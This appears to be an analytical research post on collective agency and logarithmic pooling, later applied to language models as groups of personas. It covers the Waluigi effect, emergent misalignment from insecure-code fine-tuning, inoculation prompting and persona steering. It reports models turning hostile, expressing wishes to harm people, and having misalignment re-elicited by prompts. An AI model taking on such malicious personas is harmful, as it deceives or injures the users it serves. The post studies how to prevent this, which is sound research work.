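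In Kulveit's example of a theory that fails the first requirement, agents vote and the result is a contract, which is not an agent. A logarithmic pool of distributions is itself a distribution, so it can join a larger pool. But its weight in the larger pool is not part of the distribution, so the theory still needs something external to determine how much influence each member has.

Kulveit's second requirement is to describe both conflicts between levels and wholes that gain agency at their parts' expense. Lee and colleagues cover some of these conflicts by proving that a parent can gain from a group in which its own subagents lose. They also analyse shifts of weight between members, but these only move influence from one part to another, so they don't describe how a whole comes to dominate its parts.

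Kulveit also wants to allow goals that concern other levels, such as a corporation's instrumental goal of making its employees more loyal. The logarithmic pool can express this only if some member already favours it. For any two outcomes a and b,

P(a)/P(b) = [P₁(a)/P₁(b)]^β₁ × … × [Pₙ(a)/Pₙ(b)]^βₙ.

If every member considers "more loyal" less desirable than "as loyal as now", each member's ratio of the first to the second is below one, and so is the pool's. A real corporation might still pursue loyalty because it increases profits, but pooling has no step that derives means from ends.

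The third requirement is the hardest because a distribution can represent a goal, but things without goals have distributions too. A bent coin that lands heads 60% of the time has the same distribution as Ines, who opens the café on a Sunday with 60% probability. We would have to change the circumstances to see the difference. Ines might open more often if Sundays became busier, but the coin would still land heads 60% of the time.

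A reviewer of the post, who was not convinced that the hierarchical framing is important, suggested a toy model of collective intent. A decision shows intent if some beliefs and some utility function make it the only best choice. Suppose two players can each choose heads, tails or a fair coin toss, and both choose the toss. Each may have a good reason, such as believing the other would exploit a predictable choice. But as a pair they could have chosen any of the four results directly, and a random mixture of results is never better than the best of them, so they have individual intent but no collective intent. If both choose heads, the pair has collective intent, because a utility function that values only two heads makes this the only best choice.

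By the reviewer's standard, a composite shows intent if it always chooses the outcome with the highest probability in its logarithmic pool, but not if it samples from the pool when it could have chosen an outcome directly.

A more basic objection to looking for agents at two levels is that the parts of a human mind may have different tendencies without being agents in any useful sense. The intentional stance would then work for the person but not for the parts, and there would be no hierarchy of agents to describe.

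### Two groups on which the criteria disagree

The person with the ambitious and tired subagents could be easy to predict even though both subagents lose. Suppose this person always works for an hour in the evening and then rests. An outsider could predict this from the subagents' average log utility, which is −1.14 for the mixed evening and −1.83 for each of the others. The outsider could also predict exceptions. If a deadline raised both subagents' log utility for working until midnight by 1, the average for that option would rise to −0.83, and the person would choose it.

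The predictive criterion therefore counts this person as one agent. But on an ordinary evening each subagent scores −1.14, below the −0.78 it would expect if its own distribution determined the evening. Kulveit says some people have something like an "internal dictatorship", which suppresses many of their motives. It would be strange to deny that such a person is an agent, so the predictive criterion gives the better answer here.

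The members' losses can still matter for prediction. Suppose a company's departments all lose by belonging to it. An observer who considers only changes in market prices may find that the company acts as one agent, while one who also considers a law that lets departments leave may find that it would break up. Whether the company counts as one agent then depends on which interventions the observer includes.

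In the opposite case, every member has a positive welfare gap but the members are unconnected. Suppose Ines and Tom have never met and run separate cafés in different towns, each with the same menu probabilities as before. The logarithmic pool of their distributions is unchanged, so each still has a welfare gap of +0.129. But neither café follows the pool, so the pool predicts each café's menu less well than the owner's own distribution does. If Ines could no longer buy curry ingredients, Tom's menu would stay the same.

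The welfare gap can't detect this because it depends only on the distributions and the weights. Ines and Tom lack what *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency* (2025) calls the social fabric of a group. That paper represents this fabric as a "cohesion network" and uses it as the basis for group agency. In its account, a group needs a collective goal but doesn't have to be collectively aware of it.

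Sharing a goal is not enough either. In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two agents with the same utility function choose separately between two actions. Suppose Ines and Tom, back in the same town, each decide whether to bring their half of a stall to the old market or the new one. Meeting at the old market is worth 1 to each of them, meeting at the new one is worth 2, and going to different markets is worth 0.

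A single agent would always choose the new market. But if each owner just makes the best response to the other's choice, they can also get stuck at the old one, because neither gains by moving alone. The detailed model then has two equilibria and the one-agent model has one, so the abstraction fails. It succeeds if each owner assumes the other will adapt, because both then go to the new market. The owners want the same things in both cases, so whether they form one agent depends on how they make decisions.

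### Does agency depend on the observer?

Any verdict of this kind depends on choices that the observer makes. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. They start from a common definition on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They then argue that each of these depends on a frame of reference:

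- The boundary can lie in several places. Niels Bohr's example was a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings.
- Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables the observer includes, as it did for the chess program.
- Any behaviour can appear goal-directed. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° could have the goal of keeping it at 20°, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill.
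- Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if only a change of rule does.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measurement only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. A mouse heading for some cheese could want that piece, any cheese or to stop being hungry, and its path may fit all three goals.

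Groups are especially hard to judge from outside because their members respond to one another. In another of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, two mice compete for the cheese, and one of them moves away from it. It may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. Neither the other mouse nor an observer can tell which without a view of how the first mouse thinks.

One reply is that disagreement about how to model something doesn't make it subjective. People once disagreed about whether heat was a fluid or a kind of motion, and the motion account turned out to be much better. Agency could likewise be a real pattern that only some descriptions capture. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power could help choose between frames. Saying that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill adds nothing to what physics predicts, but knowing a company's goals may let us predict how it will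 respond to a new tax.

The reply is convincing when the frames being compared are used to predict the same things. Once the variables, translations and interventions are fixed, whether a one-agent model gives the right probabilities is also a matter of fact. But two observers may want to predict different things. A customer wants to know what a company will charge, and a rival wants to know which of its departments might leave. The company could be one agent for the customer and several for the rival, without either being mistaken.

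A different objection is that prediction is the wrong test for responsibility. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), which is about language models, argues that the intentional stance explains how we anticipate a system's behaviour but doesn't establish that the system can make commitments of its own. The same would apply to the company board whose liability depends on its collective probability of an injury. Predicting the board's behaviour as if it were one agent would help an insurer set a premium, but a court would need a further reason to hold the board responsible.

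## A language model as a group of personas

Language models are easier to examine than company boards because researchers can read the probability a model gives to each possible next token, run it again with a different prompt, and alter its internal activity as it runs. A model can write in the voices of many different characters, or personas, such as a patient teacher or a con artist. Lee and colleagues treat these personas as subagents and the model as the composite agent they form. They prove theorems about such a group but report no experiments.

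### Adding scores before the softmax

As in other networks that end in a softmax, adding scores from different parts of a language model amounts to logarithmic pooling. Let zᵢ(o) be the score that part i gives to token o. We can give the parts weights βᵢ that sum to one and define each part's distribution Pᵢ(o) as proportional to exp[zᵢ(o)/βᵢ]. Raising Pᵢ(o) to the power βᵢ then gives exp zᵢ(o), up to a constant factor.

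The network contains only the scores, so an observer has to choose the weights. Suppose two parts each score "yes" one point above "no". The model's log odds for "yes" are then 2, whatever the weights. With equal weights, the corresponding members both have log odds of 2. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, they have log odds of 1.25 and 5.

The match with logarithmic pooling also depends on adding scores. Averaging the probabilities of several networks instead gives a linear pool.

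### The Waluigi effect

In 2023, Nardo claimed that training a language model to have a desirable trait makes it easier to elicit the opposite trait. For example, a role-play prompt might turn a chatbot hostile more easily after its developers trained it to be friendly. Nardo called this the Waluigi effect, after the spiteful counterpart of the Nintendo character Luigi. Lee and colleagues call the wanted persona Luigi and the opposed one Waluigi.

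Much of the early evidence for the Waluigi effect came from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes became rude and stayed rude. Critics replied that poor fine-tuning could explain this, and that more capable models follow strange prompts better anyway. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* argues that the effect should not occur for a simple trait if the training text already contains both the trait and its opposite.

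### Raising Luigi's weight while the model stays the same

To describe changes in weight, Lee and colleagues give each persona a log profile, vᵢ(o). This is the persona's log-probability for an outcome minus the average of its log-probabilities under the model's distribution P. If the personas stay fixed and their weights change by small amounts Δβᵢ, then to first order

log [P′(o)/P(o)] ≈ Σ Δβᵢ vᵢ(o),

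where P′ is the model's new distribution.

Write ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ for the covariance of two profiles under P, and ‖vᵢ‖ for a profile's standard deviation. A persona is aligned with Luigi if its covariance with Luigi's profile, v_H, is zero or more, and opposed if it is negative. Suppose Luigi's weight rises by δ, and log(P′/P) has a root-mean-square size of at most ε. The theorem then gives

Σ gainᵢ |⟨vᵢ, v_H⟩| ≥ δ‖v_H‖² − (ε + r)‖v_H‖ − Σ lossⱼ ⟨vⱼ, v_H⟩.

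The first sum covers the weight gained by opposed personas, and the last covers the weight lost by aligned ones. The term r is the error from the first-order approximation.

The proof takes the covariance of each side of the first-order formula with v_H. Luigi's extra weight contributes δ‖v_H‖². The total can be at most ε‖v_H‖, apart from the error term, because the model has hardly changed. If Luigi's contribution is larger than that, either opposed personas must gain weight or aligned ones must lose it to cancel the excess.

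For example, suppose a model can give a helpful, a vague or a harmful reply. Luigi assigns these replies probabilities in the ratio 16 : 4 : 1, Waluigi assigns them in the ratio 1 : 4 : 16, and a neutral persona assigns each a probability of one third. The neutral persona's profile is zero, so the model's distribution depends only on Luigi's weight minus Waluigi's. The last column of the table shows the result if a prompt reduced Luigi's weight to zero and the other two personas shared all the weight in proportion to their original weights.

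| | Luigi's weight | Waluigi's weight | Neutral weight | Harmful replies | Harmful replies with Luigi silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 17% | 43% |
| Luigi gains, model free to change | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 14% | 45% |
| Luigi gains, model held fixed | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 17% | 57% |

Waluigi gains weight only in the last row, where the model's distribution has to stay the same. The increase by itself leaves harmful replies at 17%. They become easier to elicit only if some prompt can suppress Luigi, and the theorem doesn't include such a prompt. If a prompt acted as evidence shared by all the personas, the first and last models would respond to it identically, because the logarithmic pool is externally Bayesian.

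In this example, the constraint must be very tight to force Waluigi's weight up. The change in the middle row gives a Kullback-Leibler divergence of only about 0.005 nats, and if the constraint allows that much, Waluigi's weight need not rise at all. If ε is 0.05, about half of what the middle row needs, Waluigi's weight must rise by at least 0.052. But a developer could reach the same distribution by raising Luigi's weight by 0.048 and leaving Waluigi's unchanged. The theorem applies only if something forces Luigi's weight up by the full 0.1.

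Lee and colleagues also state a simpler result, but no update can satisfy all its conditions. They assume that Waluigi is the only opposed persona and that no aligned persona loses weight, and conclude that Waluigi's weight must rise whenever ε + r is less than δ‖v_H‖. But the weights sum to one, so if Luigi gains and no other aligned persona loses, Waluigi has to lose. The general inequality still holds because a neutral persona, which counts as aligned, can supply the weight, as in the example.

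One reason Lee and colleagues give for keeping the model almost unchanged is that it keeps the group unanimous, which they support with their openness theorem. But that theorem applies when the members change and the weights are fixed, and here only the weights change. The original personas do keep their gains after a small enough change in weights, but they might also keep them after a larger one. In any case, ordinary training does not reward unanimity.

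Their other, more practical reason is that developers often add a penalty during fine-tuning for moving away from the original model, measured by KL(P′‖P). For small changes this is about half of ε², so limiting the divergence also limits ε. But a penalty usually discourages divergence without setting a fixed limit, and developers fine-tune a model because they want its behaviour to change. In their lay summary for the conference, Lee and colleagues write only that strengthening an aligned persona "may force" the model to strengthen an opposed one, which is closer to what they prove.

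### Eliciting a persona in order to suppress it

Lee and colleagues also propose a remedy called Waluigi shattering, in which developers deliberately bring out the unwanted persona and then suppress it. Their theorem is that, to first order, this lowers the probability of bad outcomes more than reinforcing Luigi alone does under the same limit on change.

Let A be the set of bad outcomes, and let g(o) be 1 − P(A) if o is in A and −P(A) otherwise. For a small change in the model,

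P′(A) − P(A) ≈ Σ P(o) g(o) log [P′(o)/P(o)].

The most efficient change would point directly against g, lowering the log-probability of every bad outcome equally. Developers may not be able to make that change, because they can only combine the directions S that their controls provide. Their best available change points against the projection of g onto S, the part of g that lies within S, and lowers P(A) by ε times the projection's length.

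Adding a direction w to S increases the squared length of g's projection onto S by ⟨g, u⟩²/‖u‖², where u is the part of w orthogonal to the old S. The increase is positive if w lies outside the old S and u is correlated with the bad outcomes. The theorem in the main text omits both conditions, but a corollary in the appendix states them.

Suppose a model gives 50% helpful replies, 30% vague ones, 10% insults and 10% lies, so 20% are bad. Its developers have one control, which affects only insults. With ε = 0.1, they can cut bad replies to about 17.3%. If they also elicit a deceptive persona, which gives them a control over lies, they can cut bad replies to 16%.

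The gain comes from having a second control, and an honest persona could also provide that control. Increasing honesty is the same change as reducing deception, so either persona adds the same direction to S. The theorem compares a larger set of controls with a smaller one, rather than bad personas with good ones. Reinforcing Luigi does worse only because the comparison doesn't let developers find a new way to reinforce Luigi.

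The calculation also leaves out the increase in bad replies caused by the elicitation step. If developers moved the model by 0.1 towards lying, about 22.7% of its replies would be bad. The best suppression step of the same size would then reduce this to about 18.7%, which is worse than using the insult control once. Developers can avoid this increase only if they can learn the new direction without changing the model they intend to use.

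If suppressing a persona means reducing its weight, suppression can't take the weight below zero. So if the deceptive persona starts at zero, raising its weight and then lowering it as far as possible only restores the original model. Developers could go further by subtracting the persona's scores, although a logarithmic pool does not allow this.

Lee and colleagues present the analysis as a theoretical baseline, "rather than as an immediate mechanistic identification claim about any particular model". They warn against reading the theorems as descriptions of real networks, and they call "persona", "Luigi" and "Waluigi" heuristic names.

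### A mixture of characters

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) instead treats the characters as alternatives. It describes a language model as something like an author who can write many characters, and later training as picking out and refining one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like, because some characters would be more likely than others to give the answer it contains.

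This account explains emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. For example, models trained to write insecure code have also produced text expressing a wish to harm people. According to Marks and colleagues, someone who slips security holes into code is more likely to be malicious, so the training raises the probability that the Assistant is malicious.

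A mixture has a simple formula. *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation* (2025) writes the probability of a reply y to an input x as

p(y|x) = π₁p(y|g₁, x) + … + πₖp(y|gₖ, x),

where each g is a description of a persona, and the weights π sum to one and depend on the input. This is a linear pool, so unless the personas are identical, at least one has a negative welfare gap. But it is unclear what a gap would mean in the account of Marks and colleagues, where the candidates are hypotheses about one character. A hypothesis doesn't lose anything when it becomes less probable.

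A mixture never gives an outcome a higher probability than the highest any persona gives it, but a product can, as it did for the mixed evening. To use this difference to tell a mixture from a product, researchers would have to know each persona's own probabilities. If they can choose the personas freely after seeing the result, they can fit a product to any positive distribution.

The other prediction is about what happens during a conversation. Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to be a polite character, who is rude in one reply out of a thousand, or a rude one, who is rude in half of them. The mixture gives a 25% chance that the first reply is rude. After a rude reply, the model is almost certainly writing the rude character, so the chance that the next reply is rude rises to about 50%. If the weights stay fixed, an equally weighted logarithmic pool gives a 3% chance of rudeness in every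 reply, regardless of the earlier ones.

Nardo's explanation of the Waluigi effect relies on this kind of mixture. A villain can pretend to be good, but a good character rarely acts like a villain, so one bad reply is much stronger evidence of which character the model is playing than one good reply. Nardo concluded that long conversations would tend to end with the model playing the villain.

An ideal reasoner need not ever produce a rude reply. If the polite character is never rude, each polite reply doubles the odds in its favour, and the chance that a rude reply ever appears is one half. But a model with limited memory can't accumulate evidence indefinitely. If it uses only the last ten replies, the rude character's probability never falls below 1 in 1,025, so a rude reply will eventually appear.

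### Do prompts and steering add up?

Both accounts predict that some influences on a model add in log odds. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* by bringing out a persona in two ways. They included up to 128 examples of the persona's answers in the prompt, and they used activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity.

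They used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each matching a persona such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. Their formula for the log odds of an answer that matches the persona is

am + b + γN¹⁻ᵅ,

where m is the strength of steering and N is the number of examples. The constant b represents the model's initial leaning, and α allows each further example to count for less. After fitting the four constants, Bigelow and colleagues predicted the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B at steering strengths left out of the fitting. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98. The formula also predicted how many examples would make the persona's answers more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97.

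The sum broke down at high steering strengths, and steering had no clear effect on some other models. Where the sum held, the result is good evidence that two controls over one persona add in log odds. It is only indirect evidence for Lee and colleagues' first-order formula, which concerns the weights of several personas.

The experiment also can't distinguish a mixture from a product, because Bigelow and colleagues assume that believing in the persona means giving its answer. With that assumption, log odds add in a mixture because Bayes' rule multiplies odds. They also add in a product, because the network adds scores. A test with a persona that gives the matching answer only 90% of the time would be more informative. In a mixture, the probability of that answer could never exceed 90%, however strong the evidence for the persona, but in a product it would approach 100% as more of the persona's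 score was added.

In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed one of 57 attributes in a prompt, such as a person's stated tolerance for risk, and measured the change in log odds between two answers. They tested seven pairs of models, each pair consisting of a base model and a further-trained version of it.

When Zhou and colleagues placed a trait inside a full description of a person, its effect on the base models shrank to between 2% and 10% of what it was alone. If contributions simply added, they would not shrink. Weights that sum to one could explain the shrinkage, since a trait that shared the weight equally with 19 other details would keep 5% of its effect. But then all traits should shrink by about the same factor. In Qwen2.5, separate factors for each attribute and type of question predicted the effects of inserted traits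 much better than a single factor did, explaining 12.7 percentage points more of their squared size. Zhou and colleagues caution that the prompt's length or the trait's position could have caused some of this.

The comparison of base and trained models also bears on the theorems, which let the personas' weights change but keep the personas fixed. If training worked this way, it should multiply a trait's effect by roughly the same number on every question. A single multiplier for all traits accounted for 64% to 79% of the squared size of the trained models' effects. Using separate multipliers for each trait and type of question added at most 3.1 percentage points on new questions. Much of the remainder probably comes from changes in the personas themselves.

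Effects on a model's internal activity add up in some places and not in others. *As X, Do Y* (2026) compared prompts containing a persona, a task, both or neither in Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 models. Near the start of the answer, the combined prompt's effect on internal activity was close to the sum of the persona's and the task's separate effects. Replacing the real activity with that sum also left the output nearly unchanged. This supports treating the effects of a persona and a task as approximately additive, but the study did not combine two personas.

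### Training with the unwanted persona switched on

Researchers can learn a persona's direction without first training the model to adopt it. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity that control a model's character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a persona vector is the average activity when the model shows a trait minus the average when it doesn't. Subtracting the vector as the model runs suppresses the trait, which provides the negative weight that Waluigi shattering needs and avoids most of the effort of eliciting the persona. But the directions are not always separate. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering a model's beliefs about sadness also changed its beliefs about anger.

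Developers can also add the vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards, which is called preventative steering. Fine-tuning then does less to teach the model the trait, because the vector already supplies it.

Inoculation prompting does the same with words. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions answered in Spanish and in capital letters. Without inoculation, the model learned both habits. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English once the instruction was removed, but still often used capitals. In another test, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. The model trained without inoculation used Spanish about 60% of the time, while one inoculated against Spanish reliably answered in French.

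Including the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three training sets, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour in each. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change as a whole. Marks and colleagues explain the result by saying that writing insecure code on request isn't evidence that the Assistant is malicious.

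Adding log odds would produce the same pattern. Suppose a model's log odds of answering in Spanish are −4, and the training examples require +4. Without an instruction, training adds 8. If an instruction supplies 7, training adds only 1, so the log odds without the instruction are then −3, or a 5% chance of Spanish. If the instruction supplies 10, training subtracts 2, and without the instruction the model is less likely to use Spanish than before training.

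Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), reports a case of this last kind, which it calls overinoculation, where the instruction elicited a trait so strongly that training then reduced it. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to eliciting a persona and then suppressing it. Ordinary inoculation only resembles the theorem, because training reinforces the unwanted behaviour while the instruction is present, and no suppression step follows. The unwanted persona also remains available. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" could still bring out broader misalignment.

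*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) made models misaligned and then realigned them. The models' average score on a test of self-awareness rose from 0.043 to 0.525 after the harmful training and fell only to 0.187 after realignment. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) trained models on text about misaligned AI and found that later training removed most of the effect on their personality traits, though there were inconclusive signs that some psychopathy remained. The first result shows that undoing an elicited persona can be incomplete, a drawback that the theorem leaves out. Neither result refutes the theorem, because neither paper compares the procedure with reinforcing good behaviour under the same limit on change.

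Steering a model toward the desired persona can also work well. *Large language models can drift from helpful personas to harmful ones* describes using a model's internal representation of its helpful character to keep the model close to that character. The rate of harmful responses fell from 83% to 41% in Qwen3 32B and from 65% to 33% in Llama 3.3 70B, and scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge stayed about the same or improved slightly.
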